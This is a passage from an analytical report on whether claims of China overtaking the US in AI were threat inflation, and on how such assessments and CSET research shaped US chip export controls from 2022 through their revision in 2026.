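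The people who played down the threat had interests too. Dean Garfield, who told Politico in 2018 that fears of a Chinese lead were "grounded in hysteria", was president of the Information Technology Industry Council. Its members have included Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook's parent company, and it has since opposed stronger export controls. These companies therefore had reason to stress Chinese strength when Congress discussed antitrust law and to play it down when officials discussed trade. Nvidia, which earned billions of dollars from Chinese customers, called the controls misguided. American universities relied on Chinese researchers and had reason to fear that the alarm could lead to fewer visas.

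Other critics had professional or political commitments. Malikova worked for the European Commission's competition department while the EU was preparing new rules for large technology companies, though she and Bryson wrote in a personal capacity. The AI Now Institute campaigns for such rules. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND, which the article says helped shape Washington's thinking about China. Nobody could have predicted from this funding that CSET's researchers would both argue for chip controls and produce much of the best evidence against inflated claims about Chinese spending.

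### What the people raising the alarm could reply

One defence is that a warning may look mistaken afterwards because it led people to prevent what it forecast. Allison wrote in The National Interest that his purpose was to "sound an alarm". This defence is a fair reply to anyone who condemns the NSCAI merely because China has not yet overtaken the United States. It can't excuse a false statement about the present, such as a wrong figure for what a government is already spending.

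A warning can be useful without exaggeration. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a $1 trillion loss. Spending up to $100 billion on a measure sure to prevent it would be worthwhile on average, even though the loss will probably never happen. Someone who believes the chance is 10 percent can say so and still make a strong case for acting. Calling the loss likely would deprive the public of the information it needs to decide how much to spend.

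China does not publish its military research budget, and not all of its AI systems are public. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec makes this point in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, but he adds that the real gap might be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. This secrecy should make estimates less certain, but it does not justify assuming that everything hidden favors China, especially as American companies and agencies also keep their best systems secret.

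The argument that trends matter more than current levels is much stronger. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, says the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from one or two years to a matter of months. China's share of NeurIPS authors more than tripled in six years. People who looked only at China's position in 2019 would have missed both changes. Kahl also points out that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power was in the United States or under American companies' control, compared with about 15 percent for China, so the trend in models did not extend to every input. An argument from trends also supports only claims about the future, so it does not support people who said China had already won.

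Underestimating a rival can also be harmful. In November 2021 Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote of the US Air Force told The Washington Times (2021) that Chinese military capabilities had exceeded American estimates more consistently than those of any other country in recent history, including the Soviet Union. His examples included hypersonic and nuclear weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reports a similar warning about AI from Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who advised the US military's Central Command. Moore said he had seen China move ahead in several areas.

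These are reasonable warnings against complacency, and Chinese engineers did surprise many Americans with SMIC's 7 nm chip and DeepSeek's R1. But Hinote was comparing weapons programmes with official intelligence estimates. Public forecasts about AI had often overestimated China, as Schmidt's did in 2017. Since overestimating China can also do harm, the danger of underestimating it is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but not to raise every estimate.

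### Verdicts on four claims

The table applies the four tests drawn from Kaufmann and the other scholars of threat inflation. The answers are based on the form in which each claim became well known and on evidence available at the time.

| Claim | Beyond the evidence? | Worst case presented as likely? | Contrary evidence ignored? | Double standard? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China would spend $70 billion on AI in 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Threat inflation |
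| China's data gave it an advantage in AI | In part | In part | Often | Sometimes | True for some products, inflated for AI in general |
| Chaillan: the race is already over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Threat inflation |
| NSCAI: China could pass the United States if trends do not change | No | No | Mostly not | In part | Conditional warning, with some inflated language |

There is no evidence that General Jamieson meant to mislead with her $70 billion figure. But she gave no method or definition, so her audience could not tell whether it was a cautious estimate or an extreme one. The figure became alarming when people compared it with the Pentagon's research budget, and that comparison was baseless. China's published accounts would have shown them that the government could not be spending that much on AI research.

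Chinese data did help with some products, such as face recognition, but this was weak evidence of an advantage in AI as a whole. By November 2018, Zwetsloot and colleagues had explained that data are useful mainly for questions closely related to what the data describe, and that an advantage in predicting what Chinese readers would click on might not affect the military balance. They still called it indisputable that China had much more data, but Matt Sheehan challenged that claim eight months later.

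The charge of threat inflation does not fit Lee well, because he exaggerated a Chinese advantage without presenting it as a danger. He invested in Chinese start-ups and so had a reason to make them look strong, but he argued against treating AI as an arms race. The exaggeration became threat inflation when American officials and writers used it as evidence of a general or military lead, particularly after 2019, when Sheehan's objections were easy to find. The NSCAI shares some of the blame, because in 2021 it put China ahead in data without making clear enough that a data lead in one task would not carry over to others.

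Chaillan told the Financial Times that the contest was "already over", although the United States still led in chips and top researchers, and the NSCAI had judged it ahead overall seven months earlier. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese defence experts discussed obstacles to developing and using military AI. The experts may have overstated the difficulties to win funding, but their articles are hard to reconcile with the claim that China had already won. Shanahan, who had also tried to bring AI into the American armed forces, later told the Senate that the PLA faced similar challenges and that he firmly rejected any notion that the United States had lost.

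Chaillan soon softened the claim. In Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch*, also from October 2021, he called China's growing technological power "an existential threat to our kids". But according to the headline, he said the United States was running out of time, which would mean it was not yet too late.

The NSCAI was careful to make its forecast conditional and to report that the leading indexes put America ahead. China's later progress in research and models makes the warning look sensible. The forecast's fault was vagueness rather than inflation, since the "reasonable chance" it gave China might mean 20 percent or 60.

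Parts of the commission's case were weaker. It judged that China led in integration by comparing Chinese plans with American practice, which is a mild case of the double standard. Its language was also more alarming than its forecast. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, quotes its warning that delay would leave the next generation to face "a 21st century adversary with 20th century tools". The warning describes a worst case without giving a probability, and a reader who remembered only such lines would be left with a much gloomier view than the commission's own comparison supported.

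## How did the assessments shape US export controls and security policy?

On 7 October 2022 the US government announced rules to cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Research on China's weakness in chips had a documented influence on this policy, through citations and through people who moved from CSET and the NSCAI into the White House. The influence of claims about China overtaking the US in AI is harder to trace, because officials often heard them while planning the rules but published mainly military reasons.

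### The list that Commerce didn't finish

Export controls usually work through a list, and a company must ask the government for a licence before sending a listed item abroad. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that were essential to national security but not yet controlled. The Act became law on 13 August 2018, according to Dinsmore's *BIS Requests Public Comment on Emerging Technologies* (2018).

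That November the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public how to choose them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2018) proposed looking for technologies with possible uses in weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism. It listed 14 broad categories, including AI and machine learning, which itself ranged from computer vision and speech recognition to AI chips. A law firm's summary, *Identifying and Defining Emerging Technologies Subject to Control for Export* (2018), found the categories largely consistent with those in a Pentagon report on China from earlier that year. An assessment of China may therefore have shaped the agenda from the start, though that report was chiefly about how China acquired American technology.

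By March 2021 the department had not named a single technology under this part of the Act, and the NSCAI called the delay "unacceptable". When the department restricted AI chips in 2022, it avoided the Act's procedure for emerging technologies, which would have required it to take public comments first, and said the need was too urgent to wait.

### What the NSCAI advised

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) set out the commission's detailed advice on export controls. The commission thought controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because so many people already had the algorithms. It considered hardware more promising, and thought the best target was the equipment for making advanced chips, especially lithography machines. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse by default any licence to sell China EUV machines or immersion machines, the most capable of the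 older type. The aim was to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making chips.

In *Chapter 14*, NSCAI wrote that export controls should also be used to slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies. This went beyond keeping particular weapons technology out of China.

It was much more cautious about restricting the chips themselves. It warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would probably substantially damage American chip companies and could make the United States less competitive overall. It would have let companies keep selling China high-end AI chips, provided they certified that the chips would not be used for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance and reported their sales every quarter.

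The commission cited Saif Khan's January 2021 brief for CSET, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, in its advice on lithography and again on etching tools that might be controlled later. The brief set out options for controls to slow China's construction of chip factories, starting with lithography alone. The commission was best known for warning that China could overtake the United States, but it took its proposed remedy partly from research on how far behind China was.

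### Subsidies and a larger lead

In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. Companies that took the money had to accept limits on their investments in China. Tarun Chhabra, the senior official for technology on the National Security Council (NSC), explained in Brookings' *Global China* (2022) that these "guardrails" covered the most advanced chip factories and, to a lesser extent, factories for older chips. The law also included a tax credit for chip manufacturing, which the NSCAI had recommended.

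On 16 September Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced a change of goal in Sullivan (2022), *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. For years, he said, the United States had used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. It now had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" because technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental. This in effect abandoned the goal that the NSCAI had endorsed 18 months earlier.

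Sullivan was speaking at the summit of Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which had published its own warning about China four days before. He congratulated the staff on their report and said the United States faced a competitor "determined to overtake U.S. technological leadership". This was a claim about what Beijing wanted, and he did not say that China was close to achieving it.

Two weeks later, at Brookings, Chhabra described how officials chose what to restrict. They looked for important technologies that were "hard to indigenize", meaning that China would need a long time and a lot of expertise to make them itself. He saw no point in restricting something China could copy quickly or buy from another country. Chip-making machines were clearly hard to indigenize. CSET had used the same reasoning to identify chokepoints.

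### What the October rules restricted

The rules had four main parts.

A chip needed a licence if it met two thresholds. The first was a computing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The second was the ability to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The second threshold mattered because developers split the training of a large model among thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results.

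Nvidia's A100 chip just met both thresholds. It could do 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The faster H100 exceeded both thresholds by a wide margin. Wilse-Samson, in *Chapter 4*, names both as chips that Nvidia could no longer ship to Chinese customers.

Suppliers needed a licence to sell machines or parts to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. For logic chips, that meant 16 or 14 nm and below. The rules also set limits for the two main kinds of memory chip.

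American citizens, permanent residents and companies needed a licence to help Chinese factories make such chips, even if no American product was involved. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that firms had to suspend some activities in China immediately.

**Supercomputers.** The rules restricted items for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the limits on 28 Chinese organisations that were already on an American blacklist.

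Controls on American exports alone would have had little effect, because TSMC made Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. According to DLA Piper's *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022), the rules therefore also covered goods made abroad with American technology, software or machinery. BIS would normally refuse a licence. The main exception was for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries, which it would consider case by case.

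The rules were much broader than the NSCAI's advice:

| | NSCAI, March 2021 | US policy, September–October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Stay two generations ahead | As large a lead as possible |
| Chip-making machines | Start with lithography, then consider other tools | Restrict a wide range of tools at once |
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling, with certificates and reports | Refuse most licences |
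| Allies | Act together | Act alone and seek agreement later |

### The reasons the government gave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains the official justification for the controls. BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". It also listed autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, intelligence and jamming. According to BIS, supercomputers helped China design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance tools helped it monitor its citizens.

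BIS noted that China "has announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", the goal of the 2017 plan. But this was only half a sentence in a long passage about military uses, and BIS did not claim there that China was ahead in AI or about to take the lead.

The military case was stronger on what China intended than on what it had achieved. BIS cited an intelligence assessment for China's growing nuclear arsenal, but in that passage it gave no source for its statements about military AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues' study of contracts, published a year earlier, would have supported the claim that the PLA was buying such systems but would not have shown how well they worked.

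### Did one side supply the urgency and the other the method?

One plausible explanation of the policy is that people who expected China to overtake the United States persuaded officials that they had to act, and researchers who had studied China's dependence on foreign chips showed them how. The evidence for the researchers' influence is better.

| Link | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
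| CSET to the NSCAI | The commission cited Khan's brief twice | That its advice would have been different without him |
| NSCAI to the White House | Its research director, Chris McGuire, later worked on the chip controls | That he was applying the commission's ideas |
| CSET to the White House | Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan all took posts there | What Buchanan and Khan contributed to the October rules |
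| Overtaking claim to Sullivan | He spoke to Schmidt's group and used the word "overtake" | That the claim changed his mind |
| 2017 plan to the rules | BIS cited the goal for 2030 | How much it mattered to the decision |

Chhabra had been a senior fellow at CSET, according to Indiaspora's *Tarun Chhabra*, and Jason Matheny was its founding director. *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast at which they told Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, that they were planning something big and would need his help. The breakfast was probably in spring 2022, because the article places the policy change within the following six months.

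This is the most direct evidence that people from CSET started the policy. It also shows that the September report from Schmidt's new group came too late to have prompted it, although the NSCAI's report could have. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, before the rules were finished, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which is critical of CSET's influence. It also says he had hired Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy.

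The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chris McGuire* credits McGuire with having "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's strategy for protecting technology, including all its semiconductor export controls. In the Council's podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said he had spent almost three years at the NSC, so he must have arrived well before October 2022.

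Khan's case is less clear. His biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory where he was a visiting professor, confirms that he went from CSET to the NSC as a director for technology and national security. IFP's *Saif Khan* adds that he later became the Commerce Secretary's main adviser on AI. Neither biography gives the date he joined the NSC or mentions the October rules.

Thomas Krueger, who came from outside these groups, advised the president on export controls at the NSC from 2020 to 2022. Just Security's *Thomas Krueger* lists chip-making equipment among the subjects he worked on. He began under President Trump, before any of the CSET staff arrived, so officials were probably already considering some of these controls.

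The content of the rules also differs from what CSET had recommended. Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper was about keeping China dependent on democracies for chips, and Khan's 2021 brief described the security benefits of that dependence, which require China to keep buying. If America's allies restricted chipmaking machines but went on selling most chips, Chinese companies would have less reason to build their own, and Washington could still cut off a particular buyer. The October rules restricted both the machines and the best AI chips, so CSET's work was a poor guide to the chip ban, though a good one to the equipment controls.

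There is a reasonable argument for the other half of the explanation, that the claim about China overtaking the United States created the urgency. Research on China's weakness did not by itself lead to controls, so something else must have persuaded officials to act. Ding also thought that the United States had the advantage, but he told Congress's China commission in 2019 that keeping the existing policy was defensible.

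The United States could have adopted the chip controls without fearing that China was about to take the lead. Sullivan said he wanted a larger lead because chips were fundamental to so much else. Someone who shared Buchanan's view of computing power would want to restrict chips even if China were far behind. The strongest claims that China was overtaking the United States undermine the case for controls, because if the race had been "already over" in 2021, as Chaillan put it, denying China chips would have achieved little.

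The claim about China overtaking the United States in AI probably made it easier to win support for strong measures, especially in Congress, but no document shows that officials would have decided differently without it.

### Other causes

China's policy of military-civil fusion explains the form of the rules better than the claim about China overtaking the United States does, because if officials can't separate military buyers from civilian ones, the simplest solution is to restrict the whole country. Earlier controls had named particular companies, which allowed others to buy on their behalf. Harrell (2024), a former Biden official, told Congress's China commission that such controls had become harder to enforce because China was opaque and goods could be diverted within it. Fedasiuk and colleagues had found that only 8 percent of the PLA's known AI suppliers faced specific American restrictions.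 To justify its limits on American workers, BIS wrote that military-civil fusion made it hard to tell what an item was for.

Human rights were a concern, and BIS named them as one reason to refuse licences, but they can't explain why the rules were so broad. A government worried only about surveillance could have adopted the certificates that the NSCAI proposed.

Fears about supply chains do more to explain the CHIPS Act. Sullivan said the Act would reduce America's "overreliance on foreign-produced chips". American dependence on factories in Taiwan would have been a problem even if China had no AI industry. That dependence was a reason to build factories in the United States, but not to ban chip sales to China.

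Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is an easily overlooked cause of the US export controls on China. The United States and its allies restricted technology sales to Russia, and Sullivan claimed that Russia had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. The timing fits, since Chhabra and Matheny approached Estevez within a few months of the invasion.

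The policy also grew out of earlier ones. In 2015, two years before the 2017 plan, the Obama administration's BIS blacklisted Chinese supercomputing centres because it believed they were involved in work on nuclear explosives. It added more centres in 2019 and 2021. In 2020 the Trump administration stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The October rules applied the same principle to AI chips for all of China.

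### The argument over broad controls

Ding's 2019 position and the October rules both rested on the assumption that the United States led in the most fundamental parts of AI. Ding concluded that a major change of policy was unnecessary and might damage the openness that had produced the lead, while Sullivan saw the lead as an advantage the United States could use.

Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment made the best-known case for narrower limits in April 2022. He accepted that some technology needed protection but thought the government should impose restrictions only where it could identify a serious harm and a measure likely to prevent it. He wanted the United States to rely mainly on investment at home. After the October rules, he wrote that the advocates of broad restrictions had won the debate inside the administration.

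Gregory Allen, who in 2019 had put Chinese government spending on AI in the tens of billions, gave an influential account of how the new rules fitted together. He was now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his account, Washington was blocking four routes at the same time:

1. China could not buy the best AI chips.
2. It could not design its own equivalents, because foreign factories would not make them and American design software would be harder to get.
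3. It could not make them at home, because it lacked the machines.
4. It could not build the machines, because it needed American parts.

Each restriction blocks a way around another. If only chips were banned, Chinese buyers would turn to Huawei, and if only chipmaking machines were banned, they could still buy from Nvidia. This is a good argument for the combination that CSET had not recommended, but it depends on all four restrictions working.

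The most common objection was that the controls would speed up China's efforts to become self-sufficient. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, 2024) argued that the controls gave China a reason to develop its own chipmaking machines and to buy more from third countries. American toolmakers would then lose sales and have less to spend on research.

CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses the example of solar cells. The United States never restricted the machines for making them, and China still came to dominate both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips. According to CSIS, China did better in solar than in chips because the machines are far simpler.

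Even without the controls, China was unlikely to remain content to buy foreign chips. Beijing had set up its chip fund in 2014, and Tan Tieniu was calling for control of core technologies in 2018. But the controls did push private AI developers towards Huawei's chips, which gave Huawei paying customers and engineers who could find faults in its software. The controls probably strengthened China's motive to make its own chips, but it lacked EUV machines, so the controls could still leave it further behind for many years.

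### What the controls achieved

The effects are difficult to measure because China was never fully cut off.

Nvidia found the first gap in the rules within weeks. It offered Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, below the data-transfer threshold. Nvidia later offered a similar version of the H100, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. BIS later acknowledged that such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a report reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). In their first year, the rules therefore did little to stop a Chinese company from training a leading model. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-transfer threshold and restricted a much larger set of chips.

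Other chips reached China despite the rules. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the research firm's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips that together need more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have entered the country. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips. Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad, which was often legal.

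The controls on machines had larger gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that ASML sold most of its immersion lithography systems to China in 2024. Many of these machines were barred only to particular Chinese companies. According to California Insider's *Probe Finds Loopholes Fuel China's Chipmaking Industry*, the same investigation put Chinese purchases of chip-making tools at more than $38 billion that year. Some of this was probably stockpiling by companies that expected tighter rules. Immersion machines were one of the two types that the NSCAI, relying on CSET's research, had most wanted to keep out of China. Washington and its allies had therefore followed the best-documented advice only in part.

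ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (August 2024) put SMIC's chip manufacturing about five years behind TSMC's. It quoted Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights, who said Chinese companies were two generations behind in 2024, as they had been five and ten years earlier. By that measure, the NSCAI's goal was being met both before and after the controls. A constant gap is poor evidence that the controls widened it, though they may have kept it from closing.

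There is better evidence that the controls made computing power scarce, particularly the complaint about chip bans from DeepSeek's chief executive. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls are working. He helped write them and has since told Congress, in *Protecting the Foundation*, that the controls on machines should be stronger. He has an interest in defending the policy, but DeepSeek's complaint supports him on the shortage.

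The gap between the best US and Chinese models has narrowed since early 2024. Without US export controls, Chinese developers would have had more chips, and the lag would probably be even shorter. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much shorter, because DeepSeek and others became more efficient during the same years, possibly in part because chips were scarce. So far, the controls have most clearly reduced the number of chips Chinese companies have, which limits how many customers they can serve and experiments they can run.

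### The rules in December 2026

American policy has become both looser and tighter since 2022.

The United States loosened its controls on some chip sales to China in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, would be refused, and introduced case-by-case review. A seller's shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and the seller must show that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Huawei had no comparable chip to sell, so this was a considerable retreat from Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead.

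US export control policy became tighter on Chinese companies abroad. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) covers guidance from May, which confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it uses them.

In November BIS issued an interim rule on rented computing power. The rule is meant to stop Chinese customers from avoiding the restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). Shipments to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil would now need licences, according to the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that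 the rule took effect on 19 November. Companies that already rent restricted chips to Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan from January 2025 to control chip exports to most of the world. BIS had stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new licence requirements in the five countries.

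The Journal linked the November rule to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, although it also called the rule long-awaited. The January decision let American companies sell chips that the 2022 rules were designed to withhold. Neither change followed from a new finding about how strong China was in AI.
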